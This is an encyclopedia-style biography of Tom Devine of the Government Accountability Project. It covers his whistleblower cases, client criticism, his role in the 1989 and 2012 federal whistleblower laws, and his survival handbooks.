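# Tom Devine: whistleblower lawyer and legal director of the Government Accountability Project

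## Who is Tom Devine, and what has he done at the Government Accountability Project?

Tom Devine is an American lawyer and the legal director of the Government Accountability Project (GAP), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that defends whistleblowers. He has worked there since about 1979 as a litigator, investigator and lobbyist. He campaigned for the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and its 2012 amendment, the main US laws that protect federal employees who report misconduct.

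A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work, whether to a manager, a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. Devine's definition is a little narrower. In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, *Blowing the Whistle on Corporate Wrongdoing*, he described an employee who uses free speech rights "to challenge institutional abuses of power that betray the public trust". He used almost the same words 23 years later in a speech to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, which reported the speech in *Getting the Truth into the Right Hands* (2025).

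Retaliation is when an employer fires, demotes, investigates or otherwise punishes someone for blowing the whistle. In Focus 580's *Whistleblowers*, a radio interview from the years of the Iraq war, Devine compared it to an animal's instinct to remove a threat, and he doesn't regard it as especially wicked. Employers typically investigate whistleblowers and cut them off from colleagues, which also stops them from learning anything that could add to the evidence. In his experience, his clients' motives range from religious conviction to revenge.

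### What GAP does

GAP came out of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank where Daniel Ellsberg had prepared the release of the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War. Sources differ on when GAP began. In *From the Pentagon Papers to Edward Snowden*, an interview with the whistleblower blog of the law firm Constantine Cannon, Devine dated the first version to 1976. It was then called the Project on Official Illegality and dealt mostly with people from the intelligence agencies. Kippen's 1990 Washington Monthly article, *GAP's in your defense*, put the founding in 1975. GAP counts from 1977, when it took its present name.

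Devine divides GAP's work into four parts: defending whistleblowers against retaliation, investigating what they report, lobbying for stronger laws, and teaching through law school clinics and handbooks. The investigations are meant to keep the original problem from being forgotten during the fight over someone's job.

All four involve publicity. When Kippen visited, GAP had nine lawyers, most of them just out of law school and earning between $22,000 and $40,000, and it went to court only as a last resort. Devine told Kippen that GAP aimed to win in public "so that a lawsuit isn't necessary", because a lawsuit puts the whistleblower on the defensive. He later described this to Constantine Cannon as running legal campaigns instead of just legal cases. GAP looks for people who would benefit from what the whistleblower knows, such as consumers, neighbours of a plant and members of Congress,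 and gets them to press the employer too.

The method depends on reporters trusting GAP, and Kippen found that the executive producer of *60 Minutes* grew suspicious of any group that brought him only left-wing or only right-wing causes. GAP calls itself nonpartisan, and some of its recent work supports that claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nonpartisan Whistleblower Advocacy Group Defends Grassley Arctic Frost Whistleblowers* (2026) reproduced a GAP statement defending people who had given records of an FBI investigation to Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator. GAP has also joined a lawsuit against the Pentagon on behalf of the publisher, the editor-in-chief and a reporter of the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *L4GG Sues Pentagon to Halt Retaliatory Firings*.

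### From student clinic to legal director

Devine earned his first degree at Georgetown University, where he captained a successful debating team, and then studied at Antioch School of Law in Washington. He first encountered GAP in 1977, when the lawyer he was working for spoke at one of its conferences. As a law student he attended another GAP conference, earned academic credit for organising a workshop on legal rights, and then set up a clinic that placed Antioch students at GAP, many of them nearly full time. GAP had run out of money and was close to shutting down. Devine says the students, who cost GAP nothing, kept it open until he graduated. GAP's only paid staff member and a fundraiser then found enough money to hire him as its second paid employee.

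Sources differ slightly on when Devine started law school and when he started at GAP. In the Constantine Cannon interview, he seems to place the start of law school in 1978, but he graduated in 1980 and a law degree normally takes three years, so the more usual date of 1977 is more likely. Most biographies, including Just Security's *Tom Devine*, give 1979 for his start at GAP, and WNYC's *Tom Devine* gives January 1979. Counting from the clinic's earliest days might give 1978, but January 1979 is the most exact date available and nothing contradicts it. He was still a student then, so the date must mark the start of his clinic work rather than his salaried job, which began around 1980.

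Devine became GAP's legal director sometime between March 1981 and August 1989. NRC (1981) correspondence (the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal nuclear safety regulator) addresses him as associate director in March 1981. He was legal director by August 1989, when he wrote for the magazine Southern Exposure, according to the contributor's note in Facing South's *Tom Devine*. ACFE's report of the 2025 speech is therefore wrong to credit him with 46 years as legal director, which would date the title to 1979. GAP existed before Devine arrived, although Focus 580 introduced him as a co-founder, but it might not have lasted without the clinic.

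### Four cases

The best documented of his early cases concerns the William H. Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio. In December 1979 the utility building it, Cincinnati Gas and Electric, hired a private investigator, Thomas Applegate, to find out whether employees were cheating on their hours. Applegate worked undercover at the site in early 1980 and alleged safety problems there. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff investigated that spring and issued a notice of violation, but Applegate wasn't satisfied and took his evidence to GAP.

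In a letter dated December 29, 1980, which appears in a list of documents kept by the NRC, the Office of Special Counsel, the US agency that receives federal employees' disclosures, passed Applegate and GAP's allegations about the building site to one of the NRC's commissioners. Two months later, Devine and Applegate met with eight NRC officials. The attendance list in NRC's *Meeting February 26, 1981* (1981) identifies Devine as GAP's attorney. The allegations also led the NRC's internal auditors to examine whether the agency's first investigation had been adequate, a special inquiry they had finished by August.

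Zimmer was about 97 percent complete as a nuclear plant, by one estimate, when its owners decided to convert it to coal because of its record of poor construction and quality control. It opened as a coal plant in 1991. Devine told Multinational Monitor that whistleblowers had "forced the shutdown" of a plant at that stage. He described such campaigns more modestly on Focus 580, and that account is probably closer to what happened. GAP would collect between 50 and 100 sworn statements from people who had worked on a plant, the government would then demand expensive repairs, and the utility would decide that another fuel was cheaper. At Zimmer, the utility made the decision to give up on nuclear power, but Applegate supplied the first evidence, GAP got it past the officials who had already dealt with it, and Devine argued it with those officials as GAP's lawyer.

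Devine has worked on meat and poultry inspection for longer. Hobart Bartley graded chickens for the US Department of Agriculture at a plant in Missouri. To save money, the department had introduced a faster inspection system in 1983, with fewer inspectors and up to 90 carcasses a minute passing on each line. Bartley told Kippen that his superiors expected him to approve diseased and dirty birds, and that he had seen dried blood and faeces floating in the tank where thousands of carcasses soaked. He complained inside the department without success, then went to GAP. GAP researched the story and kept urging the press to cover it until *60 Minutes* broadcast it with hidden-camera footage. Consumer groups had been pressing the poultry companies for years before Bartley came forward. Devine wrote about the industry in Southern Exposure's 1989 poultry issue. By his later count, the country stopped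 plans to let companies vouch for their own meat under the government's seal four times after 1981.

Credit is harder to divide in the case of Aldric Saucier, an Army scientist who lost his job and security clearance after criticising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme nicknamed "Star Wars". GAP represented him in 1992. Devine has called Saucier's dissent pivotal in stopping the programme's next generation, and Breaking Through Power's biography, *Tom DeVine*, goes further and lists "blocking" it among Devine's own achievements. But the Soviet Union had collapsed a few months before, so Congress had reason to reconsider the cost of missile defence even without a whistleblower. Saucier's evidence may well have helped, but it is unclear how much.

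Devine represented David Graham, a Food and Drug Administration scientist who had studied the effect of the painkiller Vioxx on the heart. Devine told the ACFE audience that Graham forced the drug off the market after showing that it had caused 50,000 fatal heart attacks. Merck, the manufacturer, however, cited its own clinical trial when it withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. Graham's findings had added to doubts about the drug that summer, but his well-known Senate testimony came in November, after the withdrawal. Devine can safely be credited with defending a scientist whose warning turned out to be sound.

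GAP often gets involved only at that later point. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told MSNBC in 2003 that his agency was about to take marshals off long-distance flights during a hijacking alert. By Devine's account, members of Congress protested and the government dropped the plan within a day. MacLean had done that himself. He was dismissed three years later, and Devine fought the long case that followed. GAP's *What is a Whistleblower?* credits Devine with winning it in the Supreme Court in 2015.

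### The claimed totals

Biographies of Devine nearly always open with how many whistleblowers he has assisted and how many laws he has helped to pass or defend. The wording barely changes from one website to the next, which suggests that it comes from a common GAP text. The count has grown steadily, and no one outside the organisation appears to have checked it. The later figures below include those in Sunshine Week's biography and in ACFE's *2025 Cliff Robertson Sentinel Award* (2025).

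| Source | Date | Whistleblowers assisted | Laws passed or defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNYC | undated, older | over 5,000 | 20 |
| Constantine Cannon | about 2014 | no figure | 28 |
| Just Security | undated | over 7,000 | 34 |
| Sunshine Week | April 2025 | more than 7,000 | 34 |
| ACFE | June 2025 | more than 8,000 | 38 |

Eight thousand people in 46 years is more than three a week. No lawyer represents clients at that rate, but the fuller versions of the biography, at Just Security and ACFE, say that he assisted people "formally or informally", which presumably includes phone calls. An undated version of GAP's home page, *We are the international leader in whistleblower advocacy*, says the whole organisation has helped over 8,000 people since 1977. ACFE gives the same figure for Devine alone. Unless the home page is older than the ACFE biography, either he has had some contact with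 nearly everyone who came to GAP, or the two counts are not really separate.

The figure for laws is loose in a different way, because it includes campaigns to defend existing laws as well as to pass new ones, and covers everything from city ordinances to the policies of international bodies. Devine was one of many campaigners in each case. The numbers are useful as a measure of how long and how widely he has worked, but they don't measure how many of the 8,000 kept their jobs.

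### Teaching and awards

Devine is an adjunct professor at the law school of the University of the District of Columbia, the successor to Antioch, where he teaches whistleblower law and supervises a clinic much like the one he started as a student. He received a Hugh Hefner First Amendment Award in 1989 and entered the Freedom of Information Hall of Fame in 2006. His most recent major honour is ACFE's Cliff Robertson Sentinel Award for 2025, listed in the association's *Awards & Recognition*. The award is inscribed "For Choosing Truth Over Self" and normally goes to whistleblowers, such as Devine's Vioxx client Graham, who won it in 2005.

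### Complaints from clients, and the replies

Some people who have dealt with GAP are critical of it. The harshest published criticism is *Tom Devine’s Whistleblower Grift*, which the freelance journalist Michael Volpe wrote for The American Conservative in January 2021. Volpe charged that Devine by then worked largely for his own benefit, often at the expense of whistleblowers. James Murtagh, a former medical professor who had exposed grant fraud, agreed, but also called Devine "the face of the whistleblower movement".

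The specific complaints are about GAP's service to its clients. Jason Piccolo, a former immigration agent, said that GAP charged him $5,000 for paper and supplies and left him to research the case law himself. Days before his trial, the agency produced a document that conflicted with part of his account, and GAP told him the case would have to be dropped. Sean Higgins, who had reported problems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, also said that he did most of the work. He lost his case after two years. Dropping a client just before trial is serious for a lawyer, though a late document that contradicts the client is one of the better reasons to do it. Both men's complaints were about GAP, and it isn't clear how much of either case Devine handled himself.

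A former employee, whom Volpe did not name, described GAP as "draconian, secretive and retaliatory" towards its own staff, and accused its managers of favouring men in pay and treatment and of lying to the board. These allegations rest on one person's account, but if true, they would be damaging for an organisation that defends whistleblowers.

Volpe also quoted a satisfied client, Paula Pedene, who helped reveal secret waiting lists at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix. She said that GAP had been "extremely helpful" when she faced a new investigation. GAP arranged meetings with Congress, wrote letters for her and helped her file a retaliation complaint with the Office of Special Counsel. Michael McCray, who helps run an annual whistleblower conference that GAP helps sponsor, said he had no reason to believe that Devine profited by sabotaging cases. He argued that GAP can't take or win every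 case, and that many people come away disappointed, as he once had himself. Devine refused to answer Volpe's questions. He wrote that he trusted neither Volpe's good faith nor his professionalism, and that GAP had pursued free speech rights for whistleblowers "with all our hearts and souls".

GAP has long counted the defence of Thomas Drake among its successes. The Justice Department prosecuted Drake, a National Security Agency official, under the Espionage Act, but the case ended with his guilty plea to a misdemeanour. Drake credited GAP with helping him but told Volpe, "Tom Devine was never my lawyer at GAP." Other lawyers there had represented him between 2010 and 2015 and had since left. Years earlier, Devine had told Constantine Cannon much the same, naming Jesselyn Radack and Kathleen McClellan as Drake's lawyers and claiming only that GAP had been "on the counsel team".

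## What did he do for the federal whistleblower laws of 1989 and 2012?

Federal employees such as Hobart Bartley, the chicken grader, gained a legal right to blow the whistle in 1978, but hardly any of them could enforce it. The Civil Service Reform Act banned retaliation and created two bodies to stop it. The Office of Special Counsel would investigate complaints, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative tribunal, would decide cases. But people whose agencies had transferred them or passed them over for promotion could get a case to the Board only if the Special Counsel took it up. Devine (2009), in *Testimony of Thomas Devine, Government Accountability Project*, counted only four rulings for whistleblowers on the merits in the Board's first 2,000 cases, from 1979 to 1988.

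In *Abuse of Authority* (1986), Devine and Donald Aplin argued that the Office of Special Counsel had become "an effective weapon against the intended beneficiaries". They quoted a 1985 exchange in which Representative Patricia Schroeder asked the Special Counsel, K. William O'Connor, whether most whistleblowers were malcontents. "That has been my experience," O'Connor replied. Devine and Aplin concluded that a right is "soft" if it depends on an official's goodwill, and that victims of retaliation needed to be able to go to court. They published a second article, *Whistleblower Protection: The Gap Between Law and Reality*, in the Howard Law Journal in 1988.

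Devine says he worked for four years on the bill that became the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA). Congress passed it unanimously in 1988, but President Reagan pocket-vetoed it, letting it die unsigned after Congress had adjourned. One of his objections was that managers would be too afraid of lawsuits to discipline anyone. Congress passed the bill unanimously again, and President George H.W. Bush signed it on 10 April 1989. At the signing, Bush called a true whistleblower "a public servant of the highest order" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Remarks on Signing the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989*, 1989).

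The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made the Office of Special Counsel independent of the Merit Systems Protection Board and let employees bring their own retaliation cases. It also changed what each side had to prove.

### How a case works

The employee first has to show that they made a protected disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) defines this as information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, serious waste of public money, abuse of power, or a significant and identifiable threat to people's health or safety. Even a mistaken belief qualifies if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably have come to the same conclusion. The disclosure can go to anyone, including a reporter, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids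 its release.

Next, the employee has to show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in a personnel action, such as a firing, a transfer or a poor performance review. A contributing factor is anything that affected the decision in any way, alone or together with other reasons. Showing that the official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards can be enough. Before 1989, employees had to show that whistleblowing was a "significant", "motivating" or even "predominant" factor.

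If the employee succeeds, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. Such evidence must leave the judge with a firm belief that the agency's claim is true. Judges look at how good the agency's reasons were, whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who weren't whistleblowers.

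In a hypothetical case, Ruth Hale inspects bridges for a federal agency. In March she tells her supervisor that he has signed off on inspections nobody carried out. In May he fires her for handing in four reports late. Her disclosure qualifies for protection because she has good reason to believe the records are false. The supervisor knew about the disclosure and fired her within two months, so the judge finds that it contributed to the firing.

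The agency then proves that the reports were late. But it had fired only one of three colleagues with similar records and warned the other two, and the supervisor had an obvious reason to want Hale gone. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the agency would have fired her anyway. The agency would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not. The law sets no percentage for clear and convincing evidence, but a judge who sees a 40 percent chance that the agency would have kept her hardly has the firm belief required, so Hale wins. If the agency had fired all three colleagues, it might well have met the higher standard, even though her disclosure played a part.

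Hale can take her case directly to the Board because the agency fired her. For a lesser action, such as a transfer, she would have to go to the Office of Special Counsel first and could go to the Board only after the Special Counsel closed her case or 120 days had passed. The Special Counsel can also bring a case for an employee, or ask the Board to postpone the agency's action for 45 days during an investigation. An administrative judge hears the evidence, and the Board's members can review the decision. An employee who loses can go to a federal appeals court, one of which has called the WPA a "procedural obstacle course".

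In his 2009 testimony, Devine complained that the Board often assumed there had been whistleblowing and retaliation, and went straight to the agency's defence. Hale would then spend her hearing arguing about late reports and never get to present her evidence about the bridges.

### What the Federal Circuit did to the law

Under the case law of the late 1990s, Hale would have lost before anyone considered the content of her reports. From 1982, the Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, heard nearly all appeals from the Board's whistleblower decisions. In *Horton v. Navy* (1995), it denied protection to employees who took their concerns to co-workers or supervisors who might themselves be responsible, and Hale told the supervisor who had signed the records. *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998) excluded disclosures that employees made as part of their job, and checking bridges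 was Hale's job.

The first of these rulings gave people a reason not to raise a problem with their supervisor, which is what most people do first. The ruling had some logic, since a wrongdoer learns nothing new from hearing about their own conduct. In *Meuwissen v. Department of the Interior* (2000), the court also excluded information that was already known, which left a second witness to the same wrongdoing without protection.

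Congress had tried to prevent this in 1989 by changing the law's wording from "a" disclosure to "any" disclosure. When it strengthened the law again in 1994, Representative Frank McCloskey explained that "any" covered disclosures to any audience, including those made as part of an employee's duties. Devine had worked on the 1994 amendments for two years, and the Federal Circuit decided *Horton* in 1995.

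Devine's main example of the court's hostility was the case of John White, an Air Force employee in Nevada who reported that an education programme was wasting money on duplicate work. Independent reviewers agreed with White, and the Secretary of the Air Force cancelled the programme. A local official nevertheless took away White's duties and moved him to a temporary metal office in the desert. White won three times before the Board. In 1999 the Federal Circuit sent the case back, ruling that the law presumes officials do their jobs properly unless there is "irrefragable proof to the contrary".

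"Irrefragable" means impossible to refute. Devine pointed out that this was a harder test than the one for sending a criminal to prison. The court dropped the word in 2004 and asked instead whether reasonable people could debate the agency's error, but White still lost because the Air Force had hired a consultant who disagreed with him. By Devine's account, later decisions limited this test to disclosures of gross mismanagement, so it was no longer a barrier for every whistleblower, as it had seemed to be in 1999.

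Devine's best-known statistic is whistleblowers' record at the Federal Circuit. In June 2009 he counted 3 wins and 200 losses in the court's final decisions on the merits since October 1994. By December 2010 the count was 3 wins in 210 cases, the figure he gave in an interview on the WNYC Studios programme On the Media. Appeals courts uphold most Board decisions unless they are arbitrary, unlawful or short of evidence, so a low success rate is normal. But a rate of about 1.4 percent is strikingly low, even given Devine's estimate in the same interview that about a third of the cases GAP checks are well founded and another third involve "phonies". The Senate committee behind the 2012 law also blamed the Federal Circuit for most of the damage to whistleblowers' rights.

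### From Frankenstein to WikiLeaks

Devine had been more hopeful ten years earlier. In *The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989* (1999), he saw "encouraging patterns" since the 1994 amendments. In an interview the following year in *The Whistleblower Protection Act*, he praised the Board's "unqualified commitment" to the law's principles, credited the Office of Special Counsel with dramatic progress, and blamed the remaining trouble on the Federal Circuit.

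By the time he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 11 June 2009, he had turned against the Board as well. The WPA was "like my professional baby", he said, and it had grown up "to be Frankenstein". He now said a fair hearing at the Board had always been a fantasy, which is hard to reconcile with his praise in 2000 or with White's three victories there. But the Board's record had become much worse, and he counted 3 wins and 53 losses for whistleblowers since 2000.

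He also argued that the Board was too small for important cases. Administrative judges had a target of 120 days per case and no protection from political pressure. Five weeks into a trial over alleged corporate fraud, one judge told Devine that it was "like a snake trying to swallow an elephant". In another case, Pentagon auditors lost their jobs after exposing a scheme to buy things that didn't exist. People went to jail over the scheme, but the judge considered only what the auditors had said about a drunken office Christmas party and ruled against them.

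Devine wanted Congress to protect every federal employee, including FBI and intelligence staff, and to let them take their cases to a jury. Opponents said this would flood the courts. Devine answered with figures from the 2002 law for employees of publicly traded companies. In the law's first three years, 491 people filed complaints, 361 of which ended at an informal stage. Of the other 130 people, 54, or about 42 percent, went to court. He applied that share to the 89 federal whistleblower cases the Board considered on the merits in 2006 and got about 37 lawsuits a year, spread over more than a thousand judges and magistrates.

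The estimate assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the option of a jury trial wouldn't lead many more people to file. But even ten times as many cases would be few compared with the roughly 250,000 civil cases federal courts receive each year. Devine's answer to Reagan's old objection was weaker. He found 175 Board decisions in disciplinary and performance appeals in the three years before the WPA and 174 in the three years after. This suggests that managers disciplined employees about as often as before, but the figures count appeals that reached a decision, not the discipline itself.

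The bill came close to passing in December 2010. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December, less than two weeks after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Two House Republicans, Peter Hoekstra and Darrell Issa, then objected that it might help WikiLeaks. Issa had supported the bill for months, according to *Dozens of Groups Urge Rep. Issa to Help Pass S. 372* (2010), a protest letter from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group allied with GAP. To satisfy the two men, the House removed the sections on intelligence employees and passed the rest on 22 December. The Senate then had to approve the new text, but about an hour before Congress adjourned, an anonymous senator blocked it with a hold, an objection that prevents quick passage.

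In *Secret Senate hold and the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act*, Devine (2011) blamed the two congressmen and the anonymous senator, whom he identified only as a Republican. He is a little unfair to Issa. In the House Oversight Committee's *Issa Supports Whistleblower Protection Act on House Floor Today* (2010), Issa urged members to vote for the revised bill, though he also attacked the administration's handling of WikiLeaks. Devine and On the Media asked listeners to phone the senators and find out who had placed the hold. By February, 82 of the 87 senators still in office had denied doing so.

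Devine did not blame WikiLeaks, but he did not regard it as a model for whistleblowers. He called it "the opposite approach" to that of most government employees, who try their own agency first, then Congress, and perhaps then the press. If all of these lead to retaliation, he argued, anonymous leaking is the only safe choice left. The sections that the House removed would have protected intelligence employees only when they used official channels, so in his view Hoekstra had helped WikiLeaks. This argument is plausible for people who mainly want a problem fixed, but less convincing for leakers who want the public to see the documents, because an internal channel can't make them public.

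Committees in both chambers unanimously approved new versions of the bill in the autumn of 2011, according to a GAP statement published by Common Dreams (2011). The House Judiciary Committee then cut the jury trials. Devine later told WNYC Studios that the head of the House Intelligence Committee had threatened to block any bill that protected intelligence staff. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act (WPEA), which President Obama signed on 27 November 2012, included neither jury trials nor protection for intelligence staff.

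### What the 2012 law changed

| Issue | Before the WPEA | Under the WPEA |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a supervisor or the wrongdoer | Often no protection | Protected |
| Information already known | No protection | Protected |
| Disclosures as part of the job | No protection | Protected, with extra proof of reprisal |
| Compensation for harm beyond lost pay and costs | Not available from the Board | Available |
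| Appeals | Federal Circuit only, in most cases | Other appeals courts too, at first for two years |
| Jury trials | None | None |
| FBI and main intelligence agencies | Outside the WPA | Outside the WPA |
| Loss of a security clearance | No review by the Board | No review by the Board |

The WPEA also stopped the Board from considering an agency's defence before finding that a disclosure contributed to the action. Agencies can no longer enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it states that whistleblower rights still apply. The law extended protection to airport baggage screeners and to scientists who report censorship of their research. It required inspectors general to appoint officials to teach employees about their rights, as described in the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection*.

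Obama had given intelligence employees some protection through a presidential directive in October 2012, but it relied on reviews within the government, and a later president could withdraw it. The 2012 law also didn't make opening a retaliatory investigation a forbidden personnel action in itself, though an employee who wins a case can recover the costs of such an investigation.

### Who else did the work

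Devine's claim to have led these campaigns rests mostly on his own testimony and GAP's publications. The Congressional Research Service names Senator Carl Levin as the sponsor of the 1989 law and doesn't mention Devine, although a legal history of this kind would rarely credit a lobbyist. Independent evidence does show that he was prominent. Congress called him to testify on the law in 2009 and 2014, and On the Media treated him as the bill's chief advocate.

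Devine couldn't have got the 2012 law passed without others. Senator Daniel Akaka sponsored the Senate bills that led to it. In the House, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Todd Platts, a Republican, took the lead, and Platts managed the final bill on the floor. GAP and the Project On Government Oversight had founded the Make It Safe Coalition, a network of some 50 organisations, and by June 2009 a letter of support had 293 signatories, from the National Taxpayers Union to Friends of the Earth. An ally's account of the 2010 defeat, Truthout's *How a Red Herring About WikiLeaks Killed Whistleblower Protections*, credits the bill's cosponsors, the White House, labour groups and other campaigners. Devine has said that the coalition led the public campaign for the law, and he seems to have been its most experienced legal specialist.

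### The law since 2012

Nearly two years after the WPEA passed, Devine told a House subcommittee that whistleblowers were living through "both the best and worst of times". Devine (2014), in *Whistleblower Protection Since Passage of the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act*, called the act landmark legislation but reported that the Federal Circuit still hadn't ruled for a whistleblower in a final decision on the merits. GAP was also seeing fewer firings and more criminal investigations, a new tactic that takes agencies little effort and frightens employees more. An agency risks little by opening an investigation, since at worst it closes the file and can open another later. He also objected to a policy of labelling ordinary jobs "sensitive", which could stop the people in them from defending themselves before the Board. The Federal Circuit had accepted the label for employees who stocked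 sunglasses in military shops.

He worried most about the case of the air marshal Robert MacLean, then before the Supreme Court. The government argued that MacLean had no protection because an agency regulation prohibited him from revealing the plan to withdraw marshals from flights. If that argument had succeeded, any agency could have used its own regulations to exempt itself from the WPA. The Court rejected it in 2015, holding that only a statute can remove protection in this way, and only if it is specific.

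Congress has added to the law several times. In 2017 it toughened discipline for managers who retaliate and protected disclosures people had made before joining the government. It also stopped requiring extra proof for disclosures made as part of an employee's job, except from employees whose main work is investigating and reporting wrongdoing. In 2018 it made the wider choice of appeals courts permanent. Devine had wanted that since at least 2009, and it may prove his most lasting gain, because a single hostile court can no longer decide what the whole law means.

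The Board has been a bigger problem than the wording of the law. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few members to issue final decisions, and thousands of appeals piled up. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a Board member, Cathy Harris, and the Board again lacked a quorum for much of that year. The Office of Special Counsel still handles disclosures. Newhouse (2026) reported on one such case that August in *Federal disability employment program faced widespread compliance problems, whistleblower investigation finds*.

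But confidence in the Board is low. Wagner (2026), in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*, described how Liz Oyer, whom the Justice Department had fired as pardon attorney, went to court instead. The Board is also losing some of its work. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, reported that in July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employment policy for the president, completed rules moving several kinds of appeal from the Board to itself.

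The right to bring a retaliation claim to the Board after going to the Special Counsel is in the statute, so a regulation can't repeal it. But employees can also raise whistleblowing as a defence when they appeal against a firing or demotion, and that route is less secure if the appeal goes to an office under the president's control. The same office appealed against John White's third victory at the Board, which gave the Federal Circuit the chance to demand irrefragable proof.

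## What do his books advise, and how did he take his ideas to companies and other countries?

In his handbooks, Devine assumes that the law alone probably won't save a whistleblower's career. GAP produced its first handbook, for federal employees, in 1977. Twenty years later, Devine set out what the organisation had learned since in *The Whistleblower's Survival Guide: Courage Without Martyrdom*, a general manual for American employees. Few similar books existed. The Australian social scientist Brian Martin, who later wrote his own handbook, *Whistleblowing*, considered Devine's the best of its time, though he noted that it was written for the United States.

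*The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide* (Devine and Maassarani, 2011) adapted the advice for employees of private companies. Devine wrote it with Tarek Maassarani, a former GAP litigator. Its seven chapters cover whether to speak, what retaliation to expect, how to prepare, where to take the information, who can help, what the law offers and how to reform it. The book also includes a sample complaint and a list of statutes. It draws on the 1997 guide, so much of its advice probably predates 2011.

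### Whether to speak, and how

Devine told the news agency Inter Press Service that the book should deter anyone who isn't prepared for a long and ugly conflict (*The Lonely Plight of the Whistleblower*, 2011). Before GAP takes a case, it asks whether the wrongdoing is serious enough to justify the risk, whether the evidence is good enough, and whether speaking up could change anything. Devine and Maassarani argue that giving up halfway can be worse than staying silent, because the employer comes out stronger. Devine later went further in *Lessons Learned from 45 Years Working with Whistleblowers*, where he said his first duty to people considering whistleblowing was to try to talk them out of it.

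The book cites a survey of whistleblowers in which 84 percent reported severe depression or anxiety, 66 percent severe financial decline and 53 percent family problems. It also cites studies in which more than 90 percent reported retaliation. Samples like these probably include too many people whose cases went badly, since someone whose supervisor fixes the problem may never think of themselves as a whistleblower. The figures are therefore more useful to someone with a hostile employer than to someone with a routine complaint.

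Employers often respond by shifting attention from the problem to the person who reported it, so the authors tell readers to expect anything embarrassing in their past to come out. Devine told the business news service SmartBrief, in *How to blow the whistle on your employer without wrecking your career*, that some companies give the whistleblower responsibility for solving the problem but no authority or money to do it.

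Shanna Devine, Tom Devine and colleagues (2010), in *Whistleblower Witch Hunts*, described 12 government employees whose agencies investigated them after they spoke up. One was Gabe Bruno, a manager at the Federal Aviation Administration. In 2001 he told two superiors that he had too few inspectors to oversee the successor to ValuJet, the airline whose 1996 crash killed all 110 people on board. Within days the agency opened a security investigation into him. GAP says he was accused of, among other things, offering sexual services to an employee whose husband had had a heart attack, when he had offered the couple his family's help. He spent nine months off the payroll, then accepted a settlement that cut his pay and required him to retire after two years.

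The book advises whistleblowers to keep a detailed record of events as they happen and to copy the relevant documents before anyone becomes suspicious. This is one of the *Thirteen Essential Survival Tips* that GAP has republished from the book. Other tips are to understate the case, because an employer will seize on any exaggeration, and to work on it only in their own time and with their own equipment. But copying documents is risky because a company may call it theft. Devine told SmartBrief that whistleblowers should consult a lawyer when they secure evidence, and he warned readers of The Tech Worker Handbook's *Fifteen lessons learned*: "You cannot commit a crime to catch a crime."

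The 2011 guide lets readers decide whether to stay anonymous. Devine had already been a main author of *The Art of Anonymous Activism* (2002), a handbook for public employees that GAP wrote with POGO and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). PEER's 2021 edition of the updated handbook, *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, which GAP first issued in 2019, recommends "delivering the message, not the messenger" where possible. POGO's page on the handbook lists advice on digital privacy and dealing with the press. Withholding a name may not be enough, because if only three people knew a fact, their employer can often guess who revealed it. Devine advises even anonymous whistleblowers to plan for exposure.

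Devine puts more trust in allies than in secrecy. The guide advises readers to talk to their families first, find out discreetly whether colleagues share their concerns, and stay on good terms with support staff. It also advises them to look outside work for legislators, journalists and campaigners with a good record. Devine says he tells clients they are "in big trouble" if all they have is strong evidence and solid legal rights.

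The guide generally recommends raising a problem inside the company before going to regulators, Congress or the press, because outsiders take a complaint more seriously if the company has had a chance to act. But Devine and Maassarani (2008) had warned in *Running the Gauntlet*, a GAP report on corporate whistleblower law, that recent Labor Department rulings denied protection to people who had complained only internally. An employee who followed the guide's sensible advice might therefore have no legal protection until they also contacted the government, which is a good reason to see a lawyer before speaking to a manager. The 2011 guide concluded that, for the time being, whistleblowers would have to rely on "their wits, not necessarily their rights".

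### Corporate employees and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies can generally fire people for almost any reason, and Congress has made exceptions for whistleblowers one subject at a time. By 2008, Devine and Maassarani had counted 40 federal laws that gave some protection to employees of companies, contractors or government corporations. A worker at a chicken plant was protected for reporting polluted water leaving the building, but not for reporting contaminated chicken.

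Deadlines could be just as arbitrary. A market fired Henry Immanuel after he objected to its throwing toxic cleaner into a rubbish container. He complained within 13 days, but to a Maryland agency that had no power over the case. He reached the right federal office after 73 days, past the 30-day deadline. The Labor Department took four and a half years to tell him he was too late.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley wrote its whistleblower section, which covered some 42 million employees of publicly traded companies. It protected them if they reported fraud or violations of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The employee's and employer's burdens of proof came from the Whistleblower Protection Act.

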